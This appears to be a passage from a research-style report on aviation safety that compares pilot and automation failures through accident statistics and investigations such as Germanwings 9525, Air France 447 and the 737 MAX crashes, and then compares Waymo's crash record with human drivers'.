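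The difference between generations 3 and 4 almost disappears when we compare two similar aircraft. Boeing's lifetime figures show 0.17 hull losses per million departures for the original A320 family (generation 4) and 0.16 for the 737 Next Generation (generation 3). The rates for hull losses with deaths are 0.07 and 0.08. The comparison disadvantages the A320, which entered service about ten years earlier, when flying was more dangerous. But it suggests that older designs account for much of generation 3's poor record.

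Airbus has a commercial interest in the result, because its aircraft made 79 percent of generation 4 flights in 2025. The grouping also puts the 737 MAX in generation 3 because it lacks full fly-by-wire controls, so its two crashes count against the older generation, even though a new automated system contributed to both.

#### Evidence for envelope protection

The best evidence for Airbus's explanation is that the rates of different kinds of accident fell by different amounts. Between aircraft generations 3 and 4, the fatal accident rate fell by 91 percent for loss of control but by only 60 percent for runway excursions. Better airlines and newer aircraft should reduce both, so they don't readily explain the difference.

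If these general improvements account for the whole 60 percent fall in runway excursions and reduced loss of control by the same proportion, they would have left loss of control at 40 percent of its generation 3 level. It fell to 9 percent, so envelope protection would account for a further reduction of about 78 percent from that level. This is a rough estimate. Training may have reduced loss of control more than runway excursions, which would make the estimate too high. Airbus credits newer technology with part of the fall in runway excursions, which would make it too low.

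Generation 4 airliners had no fatal losses of control in ten years and about 150 million flights. The 95 percent upper bound on their rate is therefore 0.02 per million flights, a third of the generation 3 rate. Envelope protection has probably prevented many accidents, but we can't tell how many from the difference in overall fatal accident rates. Airliners in both generations had two pilots, so the comparison is not evidence that automation could replace either of them.

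### Automation that takes over from the pilot

#### Ground-collision avoidance in fighters

Since 2014 the US Air Force has equipped many of its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. A warning alone would not help a pilot who had lost consciousness in a tight turn.

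By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving about a dozen pilots. If the equipped aircraft flew a combined 200,000 hours a year, a dozen saves in seven years would be roughly one per 100,000 hours. At that rate, the system would be worth having even if it sometimes failed to act, because those failures would leave the pilot no worse off than without it.

An unwanted activation could interrupt an attack or endanger another aircraft flying close by. The designers ranked doing no harm first, not getting in the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, by which time a competent pilot would normally have acted. Waiting reduces false activations but leaves less margin for error. A count of saves leaves out false activations and the crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it isn't enough to establish the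 overall benefit.

#### Emergency autoland in small aircraft

Autoland, a system made by the electronics company Garmin, lands a small aircraft if the pilot can't. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. It chooses an airport, plans a route around bad weather and high ground, tells air traffic control what is happening, and lands. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the system was first certified in May 2020 and is now available on more than 15 aircraft models, including four added in 2026. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had it.

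*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency, which ended in a safe landing. One success in one attempt is very weak evidence, because at the usual 95 percent confidence level it is consistent with a success rate as low as 5 percent. Most of the evidence that Autoland works comes from test flights and engineering analysis.

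The small number of activations is not surprising. If an average of 1,250 equipped aircraft each flew 200 hours a year, they would have flown about 1.6 million hours since May 2020. EASA's crew study put the risk of sudden, complete incapacitation among older airline pilots at about one in a million. If that is an hourly rate and applies to these pilots, we would expect one or two cases.

The single activation came in a kind of emergency that Garmin had not designed for. In December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. Autoland took over automatically and announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, but both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious. They could have cancelled it but left it on because the situation was complex.

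Regulators had accepted a lower standard of reliability for Garmin's system than they require for automatic landing on airliners. Garmin argued that a flight whose pilot is incapacitated would probably crash without the system. Designing it to the one-in-a-billion standard would have made it too expensive for many small aircraft. The Air Current reports that the FAA and EASA generally agreed.

The argument is sound for an emergency in which no pilot can fly. If 10 percent of such flights would otherwise end safely, a substitute that lands safely on 60 percent of attempts would save another 50 of every 100. If the same system replaced a healthy pilot, it would crash on 40 of every 100 landings.

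False activations can cause more crashes than the system prevents. Suppose pilots become incapacitated twice in two million flight hours, and the system saves one of those flights on average. If it also takes over from healthy pilots ten times in those hours and nobody can cancel it, it will cause four crashes. A system this unreliable must rarely activate by mistake or must let a healthy pilot take back control.

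Pilots can cancel Autoland, but Garmin gave less thought to what conscious pilots would need while the system was flying. The King Air's pilots could talk only on the emergency frequency unless they turned it off. Autoland also can't abandon a landing and try again, and the flight manual supplement doesn't mention this. Garmin is reconsidering some of its assumptions, and the FAA said it was investigating the event.

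Counting a safe landing as a save also requires judging what would have happened otherwise. Both King Air pilots were able to fly, so Autoland may not have saved anyone. The aircraft manufacturer Cirrus credits its whole-aircraft parachute with saving 270 lives, but in some cases the pilot might have landed safely without it.

### One pilot or two in business jets

Some business jets can legally fly with one pilot or two, which should make them a good test of what the second pilot contributes. Business Jet Traveler reported in 2026 that flights with one and two pilots had "nearly an equal share of accidents". It concluded that, in a handful of models, a second pilot doesn't lower the accident rate. But the article doesn't give the number of accidents or flight hours, and much of its wording matches an older article, AIN's *Accident Analysis* (2015).

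AIN examined 107 accidents around the world from 1977 to 2014, all in jets approved for one pilot:

| | One pilot | Two pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 40 | 67 |
| Fatal accidents | 20 (50%) | 30 (45%) |
| Deaths | 58 | 102 |

We can't tell from these counts which arrangement is safer without knowing how many flights each group made. The accident rates would be equal if 37 percent of the flights had one pilot. The one-pilot rate would be 2.4 times the two-pilot rate if 20 percent did, and 0.4 times if 60 percent did.

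The share of accidents that were fatal doesn't settle the question either. It measures how severe accidents were, so it misses any that a second pilot prevented. The difference between 50 and 45 percent is also too small to mean much with so few accidents.

The data may also be flawed. AIN reports that only four of the 39 two-pilot accidents outside the US register were fatal. By subtraction, 26 of the 28 on the US register were fatal. Such a large difference suggests uneven reporting or a mistake in the figures.

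Some older Cessna Citation jets normally require two pilots, but FAA exemptions had allowed specially trained pilots to fly them alone. The FAA ended these exemptions in September 2026 after reviewing 18 years of accidents, according to *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026). The older jets had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as Citation models approved for one pilot.

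This comparison doesn't measure the value of a second pilot, because both groups flew with one. It is also a rate per aircraft, so it could be misleading if one group flew more hours. Training may explain part of the difference. The FAA found incomplete and falsified records, and 13 of the 14 exemption holders it reviewed had already lost their exemptions or been refused an extension.

The FAA decided that the exemptions did not provide an equivalent level of safety. Two industry groups questioned the sudden decision, and one has formally requested the data behind it. *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in October the head of the FAA said extra training and changes to the aircraft could justify a new way to fly these jets with one pilot. A useful comparison of flights with one and two pilots would need accidents per flight hour for the same models, adjusted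 for pilot training and type of flying.

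## Accident investigations: how pilots fail and how automation fails

Investigators use flight recorders, wreckage, maintenance records and interviews to work out how a failure began and who could have stopped it, which accident rates don't show. In some cases a pilot caused the crash of an aircraft that was working perfectly, while in others a computer pushed the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it.

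### Germanwings 9525: a deliberate crash

On March 24, 2015, a Germanwings A320 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. The captain left the cockpit three minutes after the aircraft reached cruising altitude, according to BEA (2016), France's air accident investigation bureau. Twenty-nine seconds later, the co-pilot changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest setting available. The aircraft descended for ten minutes and hit a mountainside in the French Alps.

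Nothing on the aircraft was broken, and the autopilot flew the whole descent. Air traffic controllers noticed the descent within three minutes and called more than a dozen times, but they could respond only by radio. Someone outside the cockpit sounded the buzzer, and the recorder later picked up knocking, a muffled request to open the door and violent blows. A terrain warning sounded for the last 25 seconds.

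The captain could have saved the aircraft but couldn't get back into the cockpit. Airlines had fitted reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of September 11, 2001. On this aircraft, a pilot inside could move a switch to "lock", which disabled the keypad outside for five minutes at a time. The regulators who required such doors had thought mainly about attackers in the cabin.

Medical safeguards had failed earlier. The co-pilot had suffered from depression during training in 2008 and 2009, and later held a medical certificate that would lapse if the depression returned. Aviation doctors renewed the certificate every year and saw no warning signs. In December 2014 he began to have symptoms again, and two weeks before the crash a private doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. Neither he nor his doctors told the airline or the authorities. He flew on 35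 days in his last three months, and no colleague reported a concern.

The BEA found several likely reasons for his silence. The illness had probably impaired his judgement, he had borrowed about €41,000 for his training, and his insurance would not have replaced his lost income. His doctors risked prosecution in Germany if they broke confidentiality without a good enough reason. The BEA therefore favoured clearer rules for doctors, smaller financial losses for pilots who report an illness, and programmes that let pilots fly on approved antidepressants under close supervision.

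Screening every pilot more thoroughly would probably catch few dangerous ones. Specialists told the BEA that nobody can predict the onset of sudden psychosis and that a pilot can hide an illness. Suppose ten pilots in 100,000 are dangerous, and a test identifies nine of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Airlines would then ground about 1,000 healthy pilots to find nine dangerous ones.

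#### Why a second pilot is a weak safeguard against intent

Aviation doctors often use a "1 percent rule", which lets a pilot fly if the chance of sudden incapacitation is no more than 1 percent a year. That is about one in a million per hour. The usual justification assumes that incapacitation is critical during only a tenth of the flight, around take-off and landing, and that the other pilot fails to take over in one critical case in 100:

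(1 in 1,000,000) × (1 in 10) × (1 in 100) = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

This matches the limit for a catastrophic equipment failure. But it assumes that the incapacitated pilot is passive. A pilot who intends to crash can wait for the other to leave the cockpit, or resist. Without the second pilot's protection, the permitted risk has to be 100 times lower, so the BEA suggested a target of 0.01 percent for this kind of mental disorder. It admitted that the target might be hard to reach.

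Intent also weakens the other assumption, that the dangerous moment comes at random. If the captain is out of the cockpit for five minutes of a four-hour flight, a random collapse has about a 2 percent chance of happening in that time. A pilot who plans to act alone can wait for the captain to leave, which raises the chance of the dangerous moment falling in those five minutes to nearly 100 percent.

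A second pilot may not be able to stop the other from crashing the plane. The BEA lists a Royal Air Maroc flight in 1994 on which the captain deliberately flew into the ground while the co-pilot tried to stop him, and 44 people died. On a Japan Airlines flight in 1982, the captain pushed the nose down just before landing while the co-pilot pulled back, and 24 people died.

#### The door and the two-person rule

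Three days after the Germanwings crash, EASA (2015) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent measures. When one pilot leaves, a flight attendant can come in, without taking the pilot's seat, and open the door in an emergency. The BEA thought that another person's presence might also interrupt a suicidal pilot's narrow focus on the act.

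The rule lets another person through the cockpit door, which is meant to keep people out. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) covers 3,784 responses to a survey about the rule, 86 percent from individual pilots. EASA also analysed a sample of 268 responses that gave more weight to airlines, authorities and trade associations. In that sample, 165 respondents did not consider the rule effective and appropriate, and 81 did. Respondents' objections included weaker security, distraction and extra work for cabin crew. The survey measured opinions rather than risk, and EASA warned that the respondents might not represent the industry.

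In July 2016 EASA let each airline decide, based on a risk assessment, whether to require two people in the cockpit at all times, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. In February 2024 a Lufthansa co-pilot fainted while alone in the cockpit of an A321 with 205 people on board. According to CBS 58's *Lufthansa flight flew without a pilot for 10 minutes after copilot fainted*, the autopilot kept the aircraft steady even though the co-pilot unintentionally moved some controls. The captain eventually entered an emergency code, which opens the cockpit door after a delay unless someone inside blocks it. Just before the delay ended, the co-pilot recovered enough to open the door.

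The emergency code works well if a pilot faints, but a hostile pilot can block it with the lock switch. Without that switch, an attacker who forced the code out of a flight attendant could get in. The BEA considered fingerprint locks, spare keys and a door behind the toilet, but each reduced security or added cost. It recommended no change to the doors because it considered an attack from the cabin the greater threat.

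EASA reversed its position again in May 2026. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) recommends keeping two people in the cockpit at all times as the preferred approach, citing the Lufthansa case and experience in the United States, China, Japan and some European airlines. EASA concluded that the two-person rule had not introduced risks greater than the risk of a pilot being locked out of the cockpit. It wants airlines to train the second person and to avoid using the senior flight attendant, who may be needed in the cabin. The recommendation isn't binding, and an airline can do without the rule if it shows an equivalent level of safety.

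The rule is easier to justify as protection against fainting than against suicide. A flight attendant can open the door for the captain if the co-pilot is unconscious, but may not be able to stop a co-pilot who is determined to crash the plane. A toilet break also leaves one pilot alone for only a few minutes. The one-pilot cruise that Rutten and colleagues assessed would extend that to as much as two and a half hours, with the other pilot asleep.

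### Air France 447: a sensor fault and a stall

On June 1, 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, as designed. The flight controls also switched to a backup mode that lacked the normal protection against a stall.

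The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute. If the co-pilots had kept the nose and engine power near their normal cruise settings, the aircraft would probably have flown on safely. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed nearly 3,000 feet, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to support it.

A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot identified the stall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and didn't identify it either. Less than three minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

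The design of the stall warning may have added to the confusion. The computers rejected readings of the wings' angle to the air when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the measured speed rose and the warning started again. A confused pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

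French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control, so the ice did not make the crash inevitable. But the fault in the probes was well known before the accident, and Air France had only just begun to replace them.

Regulators then required airlines to fit more resistant probes, which make the fault rarer. The investigators recommended more training in stalls and manual flying, which makes the fault less dangerous, and asked regulators to consider showing pilots the angle of attack directly.

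Blaming the crash on pilot error alone ignores how much the crew's task had changed. The autopilot detected bad data and stopped using it, which is usually what a safe machine should do. But the pilots then had to diagnose the fault and fly a less protected aircraft by hand, after hours of needing to do neither. In the simulator study by Casner and colleagues, pilots had more trouble recognising failures than flying by hand, which suggests that this weakness was not limited to one crew.

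### The 737 MAX: one sensor and repeated commands

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise at a high angle of attack. To make the aircraft handle like older models, Boeing added a program called MCAS. If a sensor showed too high an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface on the tail.

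The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. A pilot could reverse the movement with a thumb switch, but MCAS could act again five seconds later. The pilots' manuals didn't describe the system.

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air crew encountered this fault on a flight to Jakarta. A repair shop had miscalibrated a replacement sensor by about 21 degrees, and mechanics had fitted it without detecting the error. The crew, who had an off-duty pilot with them in the cockpit, switched off power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. Their maintenance report left out important details, including that they had switched off the motor.

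The next morning, Lion Air flight 610 took off in the same aircraft with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain countered it repeatedly. He then gave control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft dived into the sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. One of its sensors had suddenly begun to show an angle of attack of about 75 degrees. Boeing had warned airlines about MCAS after the first crash, so this crew knew about it and switched off the stabiliser motor as Boeing advised. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the stabiliser very hard to move with the hand wheel. The crew turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and they could not recover.

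Investigators disagreed about why the sensor failed in this second accident. The Ethiopian authorities blamed an electrical fault, while the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. The NTSB also thought the Ethiopian report had too little about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power. Whatever caused the sensor to fail, a single false reading should not have been able to lead to a crash.

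The rule against catastrophic single failures didn't prevent the problem because Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as only a major failure. It expected pilots to recognise the stabiliser movement within seconds and correct it. In both crashes, the false reading also set off a stall warning and made other instruments disagree, so the pilots had several apparent problems to deal with at once.

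The safeguard might have worked if Boeing and the FAA had acted faster after the Lion Air crash. Within weeks of that crash, the FAA estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The Ethiopian crash came 19 weeks after the first.

Regulators then grounded the whole fleet of nearly 400 aircraft. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't push the nose down further than a pilot can counteract by pulling back. Pilots must also practise the failure in a simulator.

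### Qantas 72: a recovery from false data

On October 7, 2008, a Qantas A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending false readings. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received warnings that the aircraft was flying both too fast and too slowly. About two minutes later the nose suddenly dropped, throwing people and loose objects against the ceiling.

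The captain pulled back on the control stick, and the aircraft lost 650 feet before the crew recovered. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, and the aircraft lost 400 feet before they recovered. The failure injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. The crew could not identify the faulty unit's role in the dives. They didn't trust the automation to stay stable, so they flew by hand to Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport.

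Unlike the original MCAS, the A330 compared data from several units. When its computers detected a sudden spike in the angle of attack, they ignored new values for 1.2 seconds and used the last good value. This worked for isolated spikes. But if another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could treat it as valid and push the nose down to prevent a stall that did not exist.

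Australian investigators found that this was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. A failure that seriously injures a few people would probably count as hazardous, with a permitted rate of one in 10 million hours. The observed rate is within that limit, although the 95 percent upper confidence bound, about one in 6 million, is not. So the design could plausibly have met the numerical requirement even though the failure threw dozens of people against the ceiling.

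Nobody found out what made the air data unit send false readings. Units of the same type were known to have done so only three times in about 128 million hours of operation. Airbus gave crews a procedure for isolating a faulty unit and changed how the computers checked the data. Engineers could therefore fix the dangerous response to false readings without knowing what caused them.

### The JetBlue upset: one event and 6,000 aircraft

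On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down in cruise. The autopilot stayed on and the aircraft lost little altitude, but the movement injured passengers. The crew diverted to Tampa, where ambulances took at least 15 people to hospital.

Airbus traced the likely cause to a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that raise or lower the nose and bank the aircraft. It concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the computer when running a recent software version. On November 28, 2025, Airbus told airlines to correct about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service. EASA ordered airlines to make the correction before the aircraft carried passengers again, with narrow exceptions.

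Most of the aircraft only needed the previous version of the software, which took a few hours to install. Several hundred older aircraft needed new hardware. By December 1, Airbus said that fewer than 100 remained uncorrected. Because the aircraft were standardised, thousands of them had the same weakness, but airlines could also remove it from nearly all of them in a few days.

The fast response is encouraging partly because the event was mild. The manufacturer learned of the weakness from passengers' injuries, before anyone had died from it. It would have no such warning of a flaw that first showed up in a crash. An update sent to thousands of aircraft can also spread a new flaw as quickly as it removes an old one.

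### Air India 171: an undetermined cause

On June 12, 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad for London, killing 260 people, including 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a preliminary report a month later. The timings below come from StratPost's *Timeline*, which quotes the report at length.

| Seconds after liftoff | Recorded event |
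|---|---|
| 3 | The fuel control switches begin to change from "run" to "cutoff" |
| 8 | An emergency turbine starts to supply hydraulic power |
| 13 | Engine 1's switch returns to "run" |
| 17 | Engine 2's switch returns to "run" |
| 26 | A pilot sends a mayday call |
| 32 | The recording ends |

The two switches changed one second apart, and both engines lost power as their fuel supply stopped. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he hadn't. The AAIB's account doesn't identify the speakers. After the switches returned to "run", both engines relit and engine 1 began to recover, but the aircraft was too low for this to help.

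The report describes the switches as having "transitioned", which leaves open whether someone moved them deliberately or by mistake, or whether no one moved them.

STAT Times' *AAIB report finds fuel supply cut off after Air India 787 liftoff* describes a 2018 FAA bulletin about fuel switches on Boeing 737s. Some operators had found that the locking feature, which guards against accidental movement, was disengaged. The 787 has a similar switch. The FAA didn't consider the problem unsafe enough to require action, and Air India had not carried out the suggested inspections because they were optional. The Air India aircraft had no reported fuel switch defect since 2023. These facts make a faulty lock worth investigating, but they don't show that this aircraft had one.

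In July 2025 an Indian member of parliament raised concerns that the preliminary report had blamed the pilots too early. The government replied that the report contained facts and no conclusion, according to the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Report of AAIB* (2025).

The captain's father, an NGO and a law student then took the dispute to India's Supreme Court, asking for an independent investigation under its supervision. In July 2026 the government told the court that investigators had run four simulation tests and that a draft final report would be ready in October, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026). The AAIB also said that the law forbade it to give the cockpit recordings to an outside committee or the public.

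*Air India Crash* (Jain, 2026) reports that the Federation of Indian Pilots wanted the investigators to consider an American firm's findings. The government agreed that the federation could submit material and said the AAIB would deal with it if necessary. Without access to the recordings, outside experts can propose explanations but can't properly test them.

The final report on the Air India crash in Ahmedabad was not public on November 18, 2026. Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026) reports that the government said that day that the investigation was nearly finished and asked for another two to three weeks. *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages'* (Mohanty, 2026) quotes the petitioner's lawyer confirming that the report had not come out. Until it does, the crash can't count as evidence about either pilots or automation.

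### How human and automated failures differ

#### Variety and shared faults

Pilots usually fail in different ways from one another. The Germanwings co-pilot's illness did not endanger flights by other A320 pilots, whereas every 737 MAX had the same flaw in MCAS. Two crews can respond differently to the same fault, as the two Lion Air crews did on consecutive days, but the original MCAS would respond to the same false reading with the same kind of command in every aircraft.

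Pilots with the same training can share a gap in it, and none of the three pilots on Air France 447 identified the stall. Identical software doesn't necessarily fail everywhere at once. MCAS was dangerous only on an aircraft with a faulty sensor, so the crashes came months apart. A solar storm is more worrying because it could affect many aircraft at around the same time.

#### Intent and fatigue

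Software can't detect whether a pilot intends to crash. The Germanwings autopilot flew towards a mountain because the co-pilot had selected a lower altitude. Replacing pilots with software would remove them as a source of deliberate crashes, but it might make tampering a more serious threat, because an attacker could cause crashes by altering the software, possibly on many aircraft.

Computers don't get tired, bored or lonely. Investigators didn't establish fatigue as the cause of any of these accidents, but the simulator tests of one-pilot cruise showed how readily pilots can become fatigued. Machines deteriorate too, for example when probes ice over or parts wear out, but engineers can usually measure these problems more easily than a pilot's alertness.

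#### Responses to the unfamiliar

The Qantas crew had no procedure for the fault. They kept control without understanding it, and chose to land soon instead of trusting the computers, which had correctly followed their rules on data the designers had not foreseen. Of these cases, this one gives the best argument for keeping pilots, because a pilot can doubt an instrument when the aircraft is plainly doing something else.

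But people don't always respond well to unfamiliar situations. The Air France co-pilots faced a fault that had a known procedure, and they made the situation much worse. A program that held the plane's pitch and engine power steady for a minute would probably have done better. Designers can easily write such a program once they know about the fault, but it is hard to anticipate the next one.

#### Visibility and speed

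A pilot can see a colleague slump over the controls, but can't see suicidal thoughts. Software can be just as hard to understand in flight. The Lion Air pilots could feel the nose going down but had no description of the program that was pushing it. After an accident, software is easier to understand than a pilot, because engineers can feed the recorded data into the same software and reproduce its response, while investigators can only infer what a dead pilot was thinking.

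Failures also differ in how much time they leave for someone to respond. The Germanwings descent lasted ten minutes, which was long enough to intervene if anyone could have opened the cockpit door. Air France 447 fell into the sea in less than four and a half minutes, which was enough time for a crew that recognised the stall to recover. On Qantas 72, passengers hit the ceiling before the crew could do anything. A backup pilot is of little use against a failure that causes harm within a second, but can be invaluable when the aircraft keeps flying badly for several minutes.

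#### How lessons spread

A software correction can reach a fleet within days, as it did for the A320, or take 20 months, as it did for the 737 MAX. Changing how people behave can take longer. Since 2015, EASA has twice changed its advice on leaving a pilot alone in the cockpit, and training can't guarantee that a pilot will act correctly years later.

Lessons about pilots do apply more widely than fixes to automation. Better stall training helps on any aircraft, while a correction to an A330's computers does nothing for a Boeing. In 2008, false angle-of-attack data made a computer on Qantas 72 push the airliner's nose down. Ten years later, Boeing's aircraft had a system that could do the same because of false data from a single sensor.

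### Why equal failure rates can carry unequal risk

These accidents can't show whether pilots or automation fail more often, because they are well known for their severity or unusual causes. Germanwings killed 150 people, and the two 737 MAX crashes killed 346. The 260 deaths from Air India 171 would raise the pilots' total in this small group to 410 if investigators blamed a pilot, or automation's total to 606 if they blamed the aircraft. Neither result would give a failure rate, because calculating one would require counting every comparable failure and the number of flights.

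The cases can show why a failure rate is not enough. What matters is how often something fails and how often nobody stops it:

crashes = failures × share that nobody catches.

Two kinds of failure that each happen once in a million flights can cause very different numbers of crashes. The first kind causes one crash in 100 million flights if another pilot or system catches 99 percent of cases. If the second kind is deliberate and others stop only 10 percent of attempts, it causes 90 crashes in the same number of flights.

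Pilots and automation can also protect against each other's failures when they fail in different ways. The Lufthansa autopilot kept flying after the co-pilot fainted, and the Qantas pilots recovered when the computers failed. Replacing a pilot with a second computer of equal reliability could remove this protection if both computers use the same bad data.

Aircraft types with equal crash rates can also differ in how many future crashes an investigation can prevent. Suppose one type will have ten crashes from ten unrelated pilot errors, and another will have ten from a single software flaw. After the first crash, preventing a repeat of the pilot error still leaves nine crashes to come, while correcting the software prevents all nine. By this measure a shared flaw is better, provided that investigators recognise it quickly and airlines ground the aircraft until engineers have fixed it. The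 737 MAX stayed in service after its first crash, and the same software flaw contributed to a second.

The hardest choice is whether pilots or automation should have the final say. An automatic system that pulled airliners away from the ground, like the one on the F-16, might have saved Germanwings 9525 if the co-pilot could not turn it off. But a system that pilots can't overrule could also crash a healthy aircraft because of false data. If one flight in 200 million ends in a deliberate crash, or about one every five years at the current volume of flying, a system that stopped all of these crashes would be worth having for that purpose only if it caused fewer than one fatal false activation in 200 million flights. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 600 million flights without one, or roughly 15 years of flying by the whole fleet.

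## Cars and medicine: machine and human error rates, and what the public accepts

No airline carries passengers in large jets without pilots, so nobody can compare the crash rates of piloted and pilotless airliners. Researchers can compare driverless taxis with human drivers, because both use the same streets and the taxis have now had enough crashes for a meaningful comparison. In medicine, researchers can go further and randomly assign patients to care with or without AI.

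### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers. It takes the taxi figures from the crash reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and the human figures from police records in the same counties. The human figures exclude freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most.

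| Crashes over the same distance | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% | −79% to −85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% | −77% to −85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and the numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's count, which is by far the smaller sample.

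The reduction varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. For injury crashes with pedestrians, the figures are 93 and 7. The reduction was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, from 169 to 88. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers.

In most of these crashes, the other driver probably ran into the taxi. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined reports from every American operator of automated cars. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human-driven vehicles, the two numbers are equal. Driverless cars could provoke others into hitting them by braking abruptly, though Jang's data don't show this happening.

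The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The reduction in reportable crashes ranged from 35 percent in San Francisco to 76 percent in Phoenix, except in Austin, where Waymo had 4 percent more, though the sample there was small. The whole comparison is based on 64 Waymo crashes.

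Waymo's own figures show a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. They don't contradict the IIHS result, because they cover later years and leave out crashes without injuries, but the gap shows how much the percentage depends on which crashes it includes.

#### Objections to the human benchmark

Waymo compares its taxis with all drivers in the area, including drunk and exhausted ones. Comparing them with sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter test, but Waymo says nobody can calculate such drivers' crash rate because nobody records how many miles they drive. As a rough check, if drink, distraction and fatigue caused half of the 58 serious crashes expected of human drivers, Waymo's three would still be about 90 percent fewer than the remaining 29.

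Another objection is that Waymo's cars are new, while many human drivers have old ones. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 percent lower than for human drivers in general and 90 percent lower than for people driving recent models with driver-assistance systems, so the newer cars explain very little of the difference.

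People also leave many crashes unreported. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises the human injury crash rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the number of injury crashes expected of human drivers falls from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82 to 74 percent.

A better objection is that taxis driving between customers have nobody inside to injure. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car, and that this accounted for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in how often a crash injured someone. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the taxi, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as crashes that injured someone, which is good evidence that the taxis crash less. But the injury figures come from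 a service with many empty cars, so the reduction would probably be smaller if every taxi carried a passenger.

#### Objections about roads and company data

Analysts are concerned that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). None of Waymo's current cities gets much snow. The comparison with human drivers is fair because the human figures come from the same areas and similar roads, but it doesn't extend to rural highways or snowy cities. Waymo's remote staff can also advise a car in a confusing situation. Waymo's record is therefore that of a machine that drives only in some conditions and refers some doubtful cases to people.

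It also combines every version of Waymo's software, so it is weaker evidence about the newest one.

Operators must report crashes to NHTSA but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS found 50 reportable crashes involving the operator Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but without mileage it could not calculate a crash rate for either. We therefore can't assume that Waymo's good record holds for driverless cars in general.

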